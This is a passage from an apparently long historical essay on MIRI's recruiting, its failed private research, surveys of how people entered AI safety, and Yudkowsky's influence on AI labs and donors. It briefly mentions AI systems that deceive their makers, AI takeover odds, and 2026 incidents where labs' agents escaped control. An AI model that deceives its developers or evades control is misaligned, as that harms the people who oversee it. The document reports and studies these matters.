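Herreshoff joined from Google at the same time, more than four years after the first workshop. Bárász had also signed on by then, but MIRI's *July 2017 Newsletter* (2017) lists only four new full-time researchers: Herreshoff, Eisenstat, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Abram Demski. Demski had first come to a workshop in 2013.

The table draws on MIRI's *Research Workshops* and adds the November 2012 meeting. Researchers appear under the year MIRI first announced or listed them as staff, so some may have joined a little earlier.

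| Year | Workshops | People at each | New research staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 1 | 4 | None from the workshops |
| 2013 | 5 | 8–13 | None from the workshops |
| 2014 | 1 | 9 | Fallenstein, Soares |
| 2015 | 6 | 9–11 | LaVictoire, Jessica Taylor |
| 2016 | 9 | 8–20 | Ryan Carey, Andrew Critch, Scott Garrabrant |
| 2017 | 3 | 10–11 at two of them | Benson-Tilsen, Demski, Eisenstat, Herreshoff |
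| 2018–2019 | 1 for researchers in 2018, 8 for computer scientists in 2019 | 13 at the first | A net gain of eight |

At least six of the 35 researchers who attended in 2013 later joined the staff, a high proportion for a few weeks of meetings. The proportion fell when MIRI invited people it knew less well. The six weekend workshops in 2015 had 40 different outside guests, of whom only Garrabrant, Eisenstat and Demski later joined. Others contributed without joining the staff. Vanessa Kosoy, a guest in 2015, became a research associate, and Ben Levinstein, an Oxford philosopher who came that August, wrote a paper on decision theory with Soares that *The Journal of Philosophy* accepted.

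Some of the staff did not stay long. LaVictoire and Taylor had left by July 2017, about two years after they first appeared on MIRI's lists. Both took part in all three of its 2016 workshops on machine learning, and the newsletter linked a shift in MIRI's research priorities to their departure and the four arrivals. A team this small could hardly continue a line of research without the people who cared about it. Critch was back at Berkeley by November 2017.

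### Summer fellows and programmers

MIRI still needed a way to train capable people who had not spent 500 hours on logic textbooks. In June 2015, according to *Upcoming AMA with new MIRI Executive Director Nate Soares*, it was preparing a summer fellows programme with CFAR for people who wanted to learn the skills for AI alignment research. The programme was aimed mainly at mathematicians and resembled the summer school for olympiad students that the 2011 plan had postponed for lack of money. CFAR's involvement brought the teaching of rationality back into recruitment after two years in which MIRI had left it to others. By 2019, participants spent the last day of the programme writing up their ideas for publication.

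By then, MIRI (2017) had announced that it was starting new research alongside the logic and decision theory. Much of the new work involved writing software in Haskell, a programming language popular with mathematically minded programmers. MIRI therefore set up AI Risk for Computer Scientists, a series of four-and-a-half-day workshops with all expenses paid. MIRI (2019) said that it ran eight that year, planned ten for 2020, and typically drew its hires and job trials from them. The recruits included a programmer who had worked on OpenAI's bot for the computer game *Dota 2* and a physics and philosophy graduate from Oxford.

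In 2019 MIRI was again looking for very good programmers, as Yudkowsky had in 2003, but its appeal to them was far more welcoming than his recruitment page had been. It invited any programmer who loved hunting for the right abstraction to apply, visit a workshop or just ask questions.

MIRI's research team had about 11 members at the end of 2017. MIRI expected it to have 20 by February 2020 and hoped to add ten more researchers by the end of 2021. MIRI's budget grew from around $500,000 in 2011 to about $6 million in 2019.

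### Outside reviewers and a project that nobody outside could read

In 2016, Open Philanthropy sent a sample of recent papers by MIRI researchers to experts in the relevant fields for review. Yudkowsky wrote out his thoughts on MIRI's methods before the reviews came in, and MIRI sent Nick Beckstead, the programme officer, its predictions of how the reviews would go.

One review concerned a paper on a proof-checking program called HOL. The researchers had built for HOL a version of the reflection principle, a rule that lets a system rely on its own proofs. The reviewer objected that the paper discussed no case in which anyone had used the implementation. MIRI wanted the rule to help it design a self-improving AI that could trust its successors, and an example would have shown how far the paper advanced that goal. MIRI called the reviews a very valuable record of how experts responded to its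 work.

Open Philanthropy had strong reservations about MIRI's research but still made a grant. It gave MIRI another $3.75 million in October 2017 (Open Philanthropy, *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, 2017), and by 2020 it supplied most of MIRI's income.

By then outsiders could no longer review most of the work. The research that MIRI began in 2017 was private by default, and MIRI described it only in general terms, as a search for new foundations for optimisation and for forms of thinking that people could inspect. Soares hoped to find a practical basis for AI that did not depend on gradient descent, the method engineers use to train neural networks through gradual adjustments. In December 2019 he reported that progress was steady but slower than he had expected. He had spent more time clearing up his own confusions and less on producing results.

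A year later, in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed". Neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. They thought progress was too slow, given how soon general AI might arrive. Soares did not know whether to blame their execution, the difficulty of the subject or the theory behind the work. Some staff left, some tried to rescue the project and others turned to new experiments.

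The statement covered only the private project. Garrabrant had just published a new mathematical description of agents that did not assume a fixed boundary between an agent and its surroundings. Kosoy and Alex Appel, both former workshop guests, had published a theory of how to reason when all the explanations under consideration may be wrong. But the private project had been MIRI's largest effort for several years, and most of MIRI's growth after 2017 was meant to speed it up. MIRI's leaders also remained pessimistic about most of what other groups were doing.

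Soares deserves credit for announcing the failure while donors were still supporting the work. His verdict is almost the only evidence outsiders have about that work, so they cannot tell whether the team made a serious attempt at a hard problem or missed a flaw that an early outside critic would have found in a month. Wei Dai had warned in 2011 that a small private team would probably miss errors in its own definitions.

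### Whether the team ever existed

In 2009 Yudkowsky wanted a very small group with as many kinds of genius as possible. By 2017 MIRI had about 11 researchers, several of whom had proved new theorems. The blogs helped MIRI build this team. Soares came through the Sequences, and Fallenstein worked on Löb's obstacle in LessWrong posts before MIRI hired her, but Herreshoff had worked with Yudkowsky before LessWrong opened. MIRI might have found some of the others by writing to logic departments for a few years, though probably not Soares.

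Yudkowsky wanted the team to work out how to build a Friendly AI and then build one, but by December 2020 it had no approach that he or Soares believed in. The recruits may not have been good enough, though a stronger group could also have failed. Soares listed the difficulty of the subject among the possible causes, and nobody else had solved the problem, so there was no successful group to compare them with.

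The timing also worked against the plan. MIRI hired its first workshop recruits in 2014, eight years after the first posts on Overcoming Bias, and reached its planned size only as its main project was failing. Christiano, who had brought the idea to the first workshop, was working at OpenAI by 2017. Demski stayed for seven years. In 2024, as MIRI turned to public advocacy, it closed the group that had continued the work on logic and decision theory. Demski wrote on LessWrong that he had been out of a job for a little over a month (abramdemski, 2024, *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*).

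## How many researchers the community produced, 2009–2026

MIRI found about a dozen researchers through its workshops, but by 2020 most people working on AI safety had never worked there. If LessWrong also led people to jobs at universities, AI companies and other nonprofits, MIRI's staff list leaves out much of what Yudkowsky's strategy achieved. The best evidence on this comes from Open Philanthropy, which funded a large part of the field and wanted to know what had brought people into it.

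### Open Philanthropy's survey of 2020

Rose's *Introduction & Takeaways* describes a survey that Open Philanthropy ran between September and November 2020. It covered people who did, or were interested in doing, longtermist work, meaning work intended mainly to protect humanity's long-run future. Advisers recommended people whose careers looked especially valuable and who had mostly come to notice since mid-2017. Open Philanthropy invited 242 people and offered each $200. Of these, 217 filled in the questionnaire, which Rose guesses took about three hours.

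That is a very high response rate, but the choice of people matters more. Some advisers worked at organisations that the survey covered. Advisers could only recommend people they knew, so a doctoral student who had taken up AI safety in a department with no ties to California or Oxford had little chance of an invitation. Some respondents worked on preventing pandemics. Others worked on building the effective altruism and rationalist communities, and people in those jobs are likely to credit a community with their careers.

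Open Philanthropy first asked respondents to choose the four factors, which could include family and friends, that had most increased the good they could expect to do. Later it showed them a list of 34 organisations, authors and meeting places and asked how each had affected them. An influence earned one point if it had helped slightly, three if it had helped and ten if it had helped a lot, and it lost the same number of points for comparable harm. Respondents could use the strongest ratings only three times each. A course that had helped three people a lot therefore earned 30 points, as many as a blog that had simply helped ten people. Open Philanthropy also multiplied each person's points by a private estimate of the value of that person's career.

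Rose didn't publish a full ranking of influences, partly out of concern that readers would think too badly of the low scorers, but named the ones that did well on several measures. This top group included the works of Yudkowsky, Bostrom and the philosopher Peter Singer, along with the Future of Humanity Institute, local and university effective altruism groups, the Centre for Effective Altruism, and 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice. LessWrong, which respondents were meant to rate separately from Yudkowsky's writing, was in the next group with CFAR and OpenAI.

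This is a strong result for the Sequences. Rose thought most of the influences in the survey took effect between 2015 and 2018, years after Yudkowsky finished the main series and while LessWrong was declining or just recovering. The survey also tended to miss people who had entered the field earlier, so it probably understates the site's influence in its first five years.

Respondents still attributed only 20–30% of the impact from the 34 listed influences to books, blogs and other written work, against 60–70% to organisations. When they chose their own four factors, they also gave personal contact with particular people about twice as much credit as written work. A blog has a limited effect if people need a friend or an employer to turn an interest into a career. The institute had reached a similar view when it began inviting readers to live in its house.

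Compared with the other influences on the list, respondents were also more likely to feel negatively about the rationalist ones or to say that they had been harmed by them. There were exceptions, and some rationalist influences still had a large positive effect overall.

LessWrong was less prominent in the broader effective altruism survey of the same year, Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020*. The largest shares of respondents said that personal contacts (38.7%), the 80,000 Hours website (37.1%) and the charity evaluator GiveWell (32.1%) had most increased the good they could do. Groups, books and a podcast came next. But many effective altruists work on global poverty or animal welfare, and a site about reasoning and AI would probably matter less to them. Open Philanthropy's respondents were somewhat more likely than that larger sample to have discovered these ideas through LessWrong or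 the Harry Potter story.

### What the results cost

Open Philanthropy also estimated how much each organisation had spent per point it earned, after weighting for the value of people's careers. The head of LessWrong's team published some of the results in *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people*, a fundraising appeal from late 2024. LessWrong had spent $46 per point since its relaunch in 2017, 80,000 Hours $88, the Centre for Effective Altruism and its forum $223, and CFAR $273. Publishing old and new posts to a large readership was evidently a cheaper way to influence people than teaching them in person.

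SPARC, a summer course in reasoning for school pupils with mathematical talent, was by far the cheapest programme, at $9 per point. It relied mostly on volunteers, whose time the estimate doesn't include. If their unpaid work was worth four times the money SPARC spent, the true cost would be $45 per point, about the same as LessWrong's. Still, the result suggests that approaching olympiad students directly, as the doctoral student had urged the institute to do in 2009, was at least competitive with building a large readership and waiting for such students to turn up.

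### A smaller share of a larger field

In 2023 Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, ran a similar survey of 329 people. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, a March 2026 post by one of its grantmakers, gives the answers when respondents named their four main influences without a list to choose from. The LessWrong appeal gives the counts, rounded to the nearest five, when respondents chose their top four from a list of names.

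| Influence | Volunteered by | Chosen from the list by |
|---|---|---|
| University groups | 82 | 90 |
| 80,000 Hours | 66 | 125 |
| Yudkowsky's writing | 37 | 45 |
| LessWrong, apart from Yudkowsky | 12 | 40 |

LessWrong's count more than tripled when respondents saw its name on a list. They may have forgotten how much a site they had used for years had influenced them, or they may have picked it because they liked it. After the first survey, Rose had suspected that people sometimes answer whether they like an organisation instead of whether it influenced them. When she checked 50 respondents from 2020 in detail, about a fifth had named one influence without prompting and then preferred a different one from the list. The score for Yudkowsky's writing changed much less between the two questions, so it is more trustworthy.

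The volunteered answers give a rough range for the community's share. Of the 329 respondents, 37 (11%) mentioned Yudkowsky's writing, 12 mentioned LessWrong, nine the blogger Scott Alexander's writing, and seven ESPR, a European summer course on rationality. Depending on how many people mentioned more than one of these, between 11% and 20% of respondents named at least one among the main influences on their careers. A quarter named a university group.

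The same post warns that the respondents were an ad hoc sample, that some came through organisations whose job is to recruit people, and that they knew Open Philanthropy was asking. It dates most of the effects to 2020–2022. Its author thinks newcomers now more often find AI safety directly, whereas before 2023 many came to it through effective altruism.

The community's share of AI safety researchers has probably fallen since about 2017, though nobody has asked comparable people the same question often enough to prove it. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a few dozen people worked full-time on reducing the risks from advanced AI in 2017, and over a thousand did by 2025. MIRI's staff of about 11 researchers was a large part of the field in 2017. Since then, training programmes, university clubs and public interest in chatbots have brought in people who might never have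 found the community's blog posts on probability.

BlueDot Impact, which has run online courses on AI safety since 2021, is the clearest example of a route into the field other than the blogs. 80,000 Hours says it has reached more than 7,000 people, nearly 1,000 of whom now work full-time in the field. That is hard to reconcile with a field of just over a thousand people in 2025, unless almost all of them had taken a BlueDot course, the field has grown very fast since, or BlueDot uses a broader definition of a job in the field. Some BlueDot students may also have read LessWrong first, so an increase in BlueDot graduates doesn't by itself show that the blogs matter less.

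LessWrong's readership grew from about 3 million unique users in 2024 to 4.2 million in 2025. The number of people answering its reader survey fell to 61 in 2020 and recovered to 558 in 2023, according to Screwtape, though survey totals are a poor guide to the size of the audience. The community can produce more researchers every year while its share of the field falls.

### From readers to researchers

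The figures from the institute's early years allow a rough estimate of how many readers it took to find one researcher.

| Stage | Number | Arithmetic | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly visitors to LessWrong, 2011 | 100,000 | | |
| People who answered the reader survey, 2011 | 1,090 | 1,090 ÷ 100,000 | 1.1% of visitors |
| Summer residents of 2009 and minicamp participants of 2011 | 15 + 25 = 40 | 40 ÷ 1,090 | 3.7% of respondents |
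| Researchers at MIRI's workshops, 2013 | 35 | 35 ÷ 1,090 | 3.2% of respondents |
| Those researchers who later joined MIRI | at least 6 | 6 ÷ 35 | 17% of guests |

MIRI hired six people from 100,000 visitors, or about one in 17,000. If one person in a million had the necessary ability, Yudkowsky would have needed about six million readers drawn at random from the public to find six. By this estimate the site did concentrate talent, as he had hoped, provided that the people MIRI hired were as rare as he thought.

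The rows of the table do not follow one group of people from stage to stage. The 2009 residents arrived two years before the survey. Some visitors may have come to the site once by accident, while people who answer a long survey are usually regular readers. Some workshop guests may never have read LessWrong, and Herreshoff, one of the eventual hires, knew Yudkowsky before the site existed. The table also omits the year-round fellows because the institute published no total for them.

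All of these problems except the last make LessWrong's recruiting look better than it was, or at least make its effect less certain. The last, counting only MIRI's hires, makes it look worse because it leaves out everyone who went to work elsewhere. The 2023 survey gives another way to estimate the total. About 400 people worked full-time on AI safety in 2022. If 11–20% of them would have put Yudkowsky, LessWrong, Alexander or ESPR among their four main influences, that makes 44 to 80 people. The survey respondents were not a fair sample of those 400, so the true number could be well outside that range. The estimate still suggests that the community mattered to several times as many researchers as MIRI ever employed.

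### How some of them arrived

Paul Christiano is the best-known researcher to have worked closely with Yudkowsky and then gone elsewhere. He won a silver medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2008, so he was almost exactly the kind of person Yudkowsky described a year later. In 2012 he brought the main idea to the institute's first research workshop. He then chose a different line of work, and at OpenAI he studied how to train AI systems on human judgements. In 2021 he founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit in Berkeley, and by late 2024 he was working at the US government's AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. His case shows that the institute could attract such people, but he was already thinking about AI when he came to the workshop, so his interest owed little to it.

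Neel Nanda read the Harry Potter story at 14, and it led him to LessWrong and effective altruism. At 17 or 18 he met people from the community at ESPR, and at Cambridge he made friends through the effective altruism group. He still expected to work in finance, and he found AI safety "kind of weird and vague". A call with 80,000 Hours persuaded him to try it without first being certain, and put him in touch with people doing the work. He almost accepted a job at the trading firm Jane Street but instead spent a year on three internships. Working at Anthropic under Chris Olah, who studies the internal workings of neural networks, convinced him to make AI safety his career. In 2026 Nanda was a senior research scientist at Google DeepMind.

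The story and the site gave Nanda an early interest, but his career began several years later, after at least four other influences. Without the advice and the internships he would probably have become a trader. Ryan Kidd gives a similar account. He read the same story and LessWrong at school, but did not expect general AI to arrive soon until he came across the idea again through effective altruism around 2020. By then he was doing a physics doctorate in Queensland, where he helped run the university's effective altruism group. He now directs MATS, a programme that pairs new AI safety researchers with experienced mentors, so he has a larger effect on recruitment than most researchers do.

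Marius Hobbhahn came to the subject through a book rather than the blogs. Somebody gave him Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in his first week at university in 2015, and he studied cognitive science, computer science and machine learning to prepare. A personal grant removed his worry about money and a stable career, and in early 2023 he joined MATS. There he decided that AI systems that deceive their makers were the biggest problem, and that nobody was testing for it. He founded Apollo Research to test for it and was still running it in 2026. He says that Apollo "definitely wouldn't exist without MATS".

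Other people in the same collection of stories started in student groups. Adam Kaufman had feared superintelligent machines since he was young but assumed nobody would build one in his lifetime. At Harvard he joined a reading group on AI safety, made most of his close friends there, and went to a retreat where he talked to Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control untrustworthy AI. He now works at Redwood. He thinks that without the group he would have been "more depressed and confused about what I should do". The grantmaker who collected these stories says she chose them to show the range of influences, so they can't be used to estimate how common each route was.

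The people on these routes had more contact with the community than their own accounts suggest. Hobbhahn's mentor at MATS was Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, who encouraged him to start Apollo. Hubinger has said that a 2018 LessWrong post explaining Christiano's research was a major reason he came to work on it. Shlegeris had worked at MIRI before he helped lead Redwood. If Hobbhahn or Kaufman name four influences in a survey, they will list a book, a club or a training course, and leave out a blog that shaped the person who taught them. But if every indirect influence counts in full, several organisations can each claim the same career, and the total will exceed the number of researchers.

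### Who would have come anyway

A career is evidence for Yudkowsky's strategy only to the extent that the strategy changed it. If someone had a 30% chance of working on AI safety without the blogs and an 80% chance after reading them, the blogs raised that chance by 50 percentage points, which counts as half a career. Someone whose chance was 80% with or without the blogs adds nothing to the total, even if he read every post.

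The number of careers that Yudkowsky's writing added therefore depends on how much it influenced the 37 people who named it without being prompted in 2023. If it raised their chances of doing the work by 50 points on average, it added 18 or 19 careers. If it raised them by ten points, it added about four. 80,000 Hours makes the same kind of calculation for BlueDot. It assumes that BlueDot's courses made nearly 1,000 people about 10% more likely to join the field and credits it with almost 100 careers, an estimate that is only as reliable as the 10% assumption.

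People are poor judges of what they would have done otherwise. A researcher may remember the post that moved him, but he doesn't know what he would have read later had he missed it. Nadeau, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving whose story is in the same collection, had decided at school that human-level AI would arrive in his lifetime and that it mattered how this went, but he did not know that anybody worked on the problem. He and Kaufman were both already concerned about AI when contact with other people gave them a way into the field. As more people grew worried about AI after 2022, the number who would have found the subject without LessWrong must have grown too, so less of the recent recruitment can be credited to the site.

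Sometimes the effect is only to bring a person in earlier. Catherine Brewer, who works on AI governance at Coefficient Giving, guessed that friends in Oxford had made her take AI safety seriously about six months sooner. If that was their whole effect, they added half a year of her work. But half a year could matter a lot in 2009, when hardly anyone worked on the subject, or if it led to a fellowship she would otherwise have missed.

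The community's contribution also depends on whom employers would otherwise have hired. If a reader of the Sequences takes a job that an equally good candidate would have filled, the field gains only the work that candidate does elsewhere. 80,000 Hours argues that the gap between the best applicant for an AI safety job and the next one is often large. Such a gap makes additional able people valuable and favours looking for a few exceptional recruits over producing hundreds of acceptable applicants.

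The people whom the community put off are the hardest to count. Rose says the 2020 survey consists mainly of success stories, since anyone the community had wholly repelled would not have been among the respondents. The more frequent negative ratings for rationalist organisations come from people who stayed. Suppose Yudkowsky's writing added 18.5 careers, as in the higher estimate above, but lowered 200 other people's chances of such a career by ten percentage points each. The expected loss would be 20 careers, for a net loss of 1.5, but surveys of researchers would still show his writing as a major success.

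Nobody knows whether bad impressions have put two people off AI safety or 200. 80,000 Hours believes that few people give up on the field after one bad impression, and that even a mediocre introduction often makes them curious. But it admits that people who never get involved are hard to survey. It suggests that the most capable people may be easier to discourage, because they have high standards and good alternatives. If so, this especially hurts Yudkowsky's approach, which depended more on a few exceptional people than on a large audience.

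Popular fellowships could measure their effect on careers better by admitting some applicants at random. They now attract far more applicants than they can admit, and one policy fellowship has received thousands of applications in a single round. An organiser could rank the applicants, admit the best, choose at random among those near the cut-off, and compare the careers of the borderline applicants who were and were not chosen after five years. The larger number of applicants would make this easier than it was for the 2011 minicamp. The same test is impossible for the Sequences because anyone can read them, so estimates of the blogs' effect will always depend on judgement.

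### Yudkowsky's own verdict

Yudkowsky judged the result by a much stricter standard than the surveys. In June 2022 he published *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* on LessWrong, giving his reasons for expecting superintelligent AI to kill everyone. In the last part, he wrote that the field trying to prevent this was not making real progress and couldn't recognise progress if it occurred. He thought most of its members had chosen problems on which they could appear to succeed and publish a paper.

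He also gave up two ideas that had guided the search for recruits. In 2009 he had looked for olympiad medals and other proof of brilliance. He now warned that people with such proof had usually earned it in fields where one quickly learns whether an answer is right, and that they might do far worse without that feedback. He still thought that very talented people in their twenties who had done the reading had better odds than a stranger off the street. He was even more doubtful about teaching. He had noticed the dangers without being persuaded, and he found it hard to expect real alignment work from somebody who had waited for a persuasive argument. He did not know how to train others to notice such dangers on their own. This was close to saying that the strategy he had followed since 2006 could not have worked.

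In "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities" (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky cited the list itself as evidence that he had no replacement, since nobody else had written it during the years he was busy with other things. He had known that he lacked the stamina to be a star researcher and had tried very hard to replace himself. He wrote that still having to write the list himself was "not what surviving worlds look like".

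Yudkowsky's test is unfair to the people his writing reached. He had been publishing the arguments on that list for two decades, so somebody who read him at 14 could hardly come up with them unprompted. A researcher who thought other difficulties mattered more would have written a different list, which Yudkowsky might not have counted. A field could therefore fail the test because it lacked talent or because its members disagreed with him.

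Christiano made a similar objection two weeks later in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He agreed with much of the warning and thought AI might well take over. But he regarded the list as mostly teaching and rhetoric, which others had no particular reason to write first, and he thought its choice of important points reflected Yudkowsky's interests. His own centre had published a report on how to get an AI to reveal what it knows, which by his count described at least ten difficulties as serious as those on the list, about half of which the list did not include. He also thought researchers could learn a good deal from experiments on weaker systems before a mistake became fatal, which would make the work of people like Nanda and Hobbhahn much more useful than Yudkowsky thought.

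In April 2022, Yudkowsky announced on LessWrong that MIRI no longer expected humanity to survive and should try to "die with dignity". John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, later said he would not be surprised if most people who entered alignment in the following year had done so mainly because of that post. New arrivals told him that they had not realised how bad things were, or had assumed that MIRI was dealing with it. His impression comes from occasional conversations, and ChatGPT was released during the same year. But if he is even partly right, the post brought more people into alignment than Yudkowsky had recruited in several of the years when he was trying to build MIRI's team.

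## Influence on laboratories, donors and governments, 2010–2026

Surveys of researchers leave out the investors, company founders and, from 2023, politicians who had the most control over how fast AI advanced. Several of them knew Yudkowsky or had read him, but the evidence of his influence on them is uneven. Some have described their motives and some left emails or grant records, while for others the only evidence is that they knew him.

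### The donors

Peter Thiel was the institute's first large donor. Besides helping to pay for the Summits, his foundation gave about $1.6 million, according to MIRI's old list of its top contributors. Thiel knew Yudkowsky and respected his work, but there is little sign that Yudkowsky changed Thiel's opinions. In later talks Thiel complained that the group had gone from transhumanists to Luddites. The most important result of their acquaintance was the first investment in DeepMind.

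Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who became rich as a co-founder of Skype, is a better example of the writing's influence. He has told interviewers that he read Yudkowsky's essays, met him in 2009 and came away convinced. He had no earlier stake in the subject and dates his interest to that reading, which makes this one of the strongest links in the history. Tallinn later helped found the research centre at Cambridge and the Future of Life Institute, and he finances the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which gives money to many groups working on AI risk.

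Effective altruists began giving later but gave more. Most of their money came from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, through Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky, who ran it, had advised donors against giving to the Singularity Institute in 2012, but in 2016 he explained that he had changed his mind about the importance of AI risk. By then he was close to some of the institute's people. Shulman advised Open Philanthropy, and Muehlhauser left MIRI for it in 2015 and later led its grants on AI policy. But Karnofsky also listened to machine-learning researchers such as Dario Amodei, so the community deserves only part of the credit.

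*Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) — Total Funding Raised*, a page on the aggregator Longterm Wiki, estimates that Open Philanthropy gave MIRI about $14.8 million between 2016 and 2020, though it marks its total for all donors as unverifiable. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million, about twice as much, and Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board. The grant announcement disclosed that he shared a house with Amodei and Paul Christiano, who both worked at OpenAI, and was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. By then, people who had come to fear AI were funding some of its development in the hope of steering it.

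### How the warning reached OpenAI and Anthropic

DeepMind's founders wanted to build general AI before Yudkowsky introduced them to Thiel. One of them, Shane Legg, traces his interest to a book by Kurzweil that he read around 2000. The Singularity Institute's Canadian affiliate encouraged him with a $10,000 prize for his doctoral work on superintelligent machines, but he had already chosen the subject.

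OpenAI owes more to the warnings about AI. In February 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival, and recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. He thanked Muehlhauser, still MIRI's director, and Dario Amodei for reading drafts. In May, in an email that a lawsuit later made public, he told Elon Musk that almost certainly no one could stop humanity from developing AI, so someone other than Google, which had bought DeepMind the year before, should do it first. Altman, Musk and several researchers announced OpenAI that December.

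In February 2023, three months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI [artificial general intelligence] than anyone else". He said Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, helped DeepMind get money when hardly anyone respectable took the idea seriously, and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. He added that Yudkowsky might one day deserve the Nobel Peace Prize for this.

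Altman was needling a critic who thought his company might kill everyone, and the superlative is hard to take literally, since Yudkowsky did not invent any of the methods that OpenAI used. But other accounts confirm that Yudkowsky played a part in DeepMind's funding, and Altman is a good witness to why he started his own company. Altman's email to Musk indirectly supports his account. He wanted a rival to Google because he already thought that whoever built general AI first would matter enormously, a view the institute held long before it was common in Silicon Valley. He could also have got that view from Bostrom, whose book he had just recommended.

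Anthropic's ties are mainly to effective altruism. Dario and Daniela Amodei founded the company in 2021 with other people who had left OpenAI. Tallinn led its first investment round, of $124 million, and Moskovitz took part. Tallinn's investment is the best-documented link between Yudkowsky's essays and Anthropic. He had doubts about it, and told the news site Semafor in 2023 that a safety-minded laboratory was welcome but was also a form of proliferation. In 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency billionaire who had promised his fortune to effective altruist causes, led a second round of $580 million. His exchange collapsed that November, and a jury later convicted him of fraud.

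### Whether the warnings hastened AI

To warn people that AI could end the world, Yudkowsky first had to persuade them that somebody could build a superhuman machine and that it would matter more than anything else. A reader could accept those two claims and reject the rest of his argument. An ambitious reader could then conclude that if somebody was bound to build the machine, a careful person should build it first, and see himself as that person.

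Altman's argument in his email to Musk was much like the institute's earlier argument for its own team. MIRI now says on its website that Yudkowsky and the Atkinses founded it "with the goal of accelerating progress" towards smarter-than-human AI. After it grew more cautious, it still intended its own small team to build the first one. Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, complained to the podcast host Shapira in *Holly Elmore Picks a FIGHT With Eliezer Yudkowsky!?* that Yudkowsky had never asked himself whether it was acceptable to make that choice for the whole world. Shapira replied that Yudkowsky would probably have involved more people as he got closer.

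Safety research also helped AI developers. At OpenAI between 2017 and 2021, Christiano helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. The method came out of work on getting AI to do what people want. *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) describes it as a key technique that made ChatGPT possible. In 2023 Christiano argued on LessWrong that he had not sped up AI development by much, because companies would soon have found another way to make their models useful. In his 2026 lectures he put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly even if developers built AI as fast and as easily as they could, and thought the world should probably slow down at once.

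The most common reply to the whole objection is that deep learning would have advanced anyway, and his defence is a version of it. In 2012 Geoffrey Hinton and two students at Toronto won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin with a neural network trained on graphics chips. Google bought their company the next year, before it bought DeepMind. In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Hardly any of this came out of the rationalist community, and Yudkowsky had expected little from neural networks.

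The reply explains the scientific progress better than the race to sell products based on it. Google had a capable chatbot by 2021 but did not release it to the public. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google and others rushed to release their own products. Without OpenAI, the same systems would probably have arrived, but perhaps later and with less funding.

By the 2023 survey's estimate, the community was a main influence on 44 to 80 of the people working on AI safety in 2022. If each works for ten years, they will do 440 to 800 years of research. The field had over a thousand people by 2025, so delaying powerful AI by one year would now add at least 1,000 years of research. On this measure, the community did more harm than good if it brought powerful AI forward by more than about five to ten months. This calculation overstates the community's contribution by crediting it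 with the whole of each career. It may also understate the benefit by treating the companies that would have led without OpenAI and Anthropic as equally careful.

Some of Yudkowsky's defenders reject that assumption and think laboratories whose founders had at least heard the warnings are a better outcome than a race among hedge funds and advertising companies. Events in 2026 give this view some support. Anthropic said in June that the world should have the option of slowing or pausing AI development, and in September Altman and Musk backed Amodei's call to pace it. But the founders' worries did not keep their agents under control, and the worst accidents of the summer also happened at OpenAI and Anthropic.

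Nobody knows whether Altman and Musk would have started a similar laboratory if they had read only Bostrom, or how long DeepMind would have taken to find another investor. Altman's testimony is a single remark on social media. A fuller account from him or Musk of what they had read by 2015, and what they thought of it, would be more useful than further general argument.

### MIRI's public campaign, 2023–2026

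MIRI gave up on solving alignment in time before it began asking governments to stop advanced AI development. In March 2023 Yudkowsky called in *TIME* for a worldwide shutdown of large AI training runs. Later that year Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, submitted a statement to a forum on AI held by the leader of the US Senate. He wrote that humanity was nowhere near solving alignment and that building smarter-than-human AI before doing so would most likely cause human extinction, though he did not think present systems posed that threat. In January 2024 MIRI put policy and communication ahead of research (MIRI 2024). That year it enlarged its communications staff and began a programme on what it calls technical governance, the practical means of enforcing limits on AI.

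Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* on 16 September 2025. They argue that nobody can choose what modern AI systems will want, because engineers grow them through training instead of designing them, and that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would kill everyone. Yudkowsky had once planned to teach people to reason before presenting the case for working on AI, but he and Soares now took a stronger claim directly to the general public.

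According to MIRI (2025), the book reached seventh place on the *New York Times* nonfiction list. The list ranks books by their sales in a single week, and an author with a large online following can get a book onto it without reaching many new readers. MIRI spent far more on producing and promoting the book than the book earned. Its admirers included Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of deep learning; the economist Ben Bernanke; the actress Whoopi Goldberg; and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump.

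MIRI called journalists' reactions to the book polarised. Clara Collier, in the magazine *Asterisk*, thought it easier to read than the authors' earlier work but less coherent. Her main complaint was that their conclusion had not changed since 2008, although AI had changed completely. Today's systems learn from human writing, which might give them something like human values. MIRI's defenders answer that the case has always depended only on how capable a system becomes and how exactly engineers can set its goals, not on how they build it. If so, almost no discovery about present-day systems could refute the argument, which makes it very hard to test.

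Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu made that charge in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025). They had an interest in the dispute, since they run Mechanize, a company that aims to automate human work, and were answering people who said it would destroy the world. Barnett had written on LessWrong for years and, like Hanson, knew the argument well but did not accept it.

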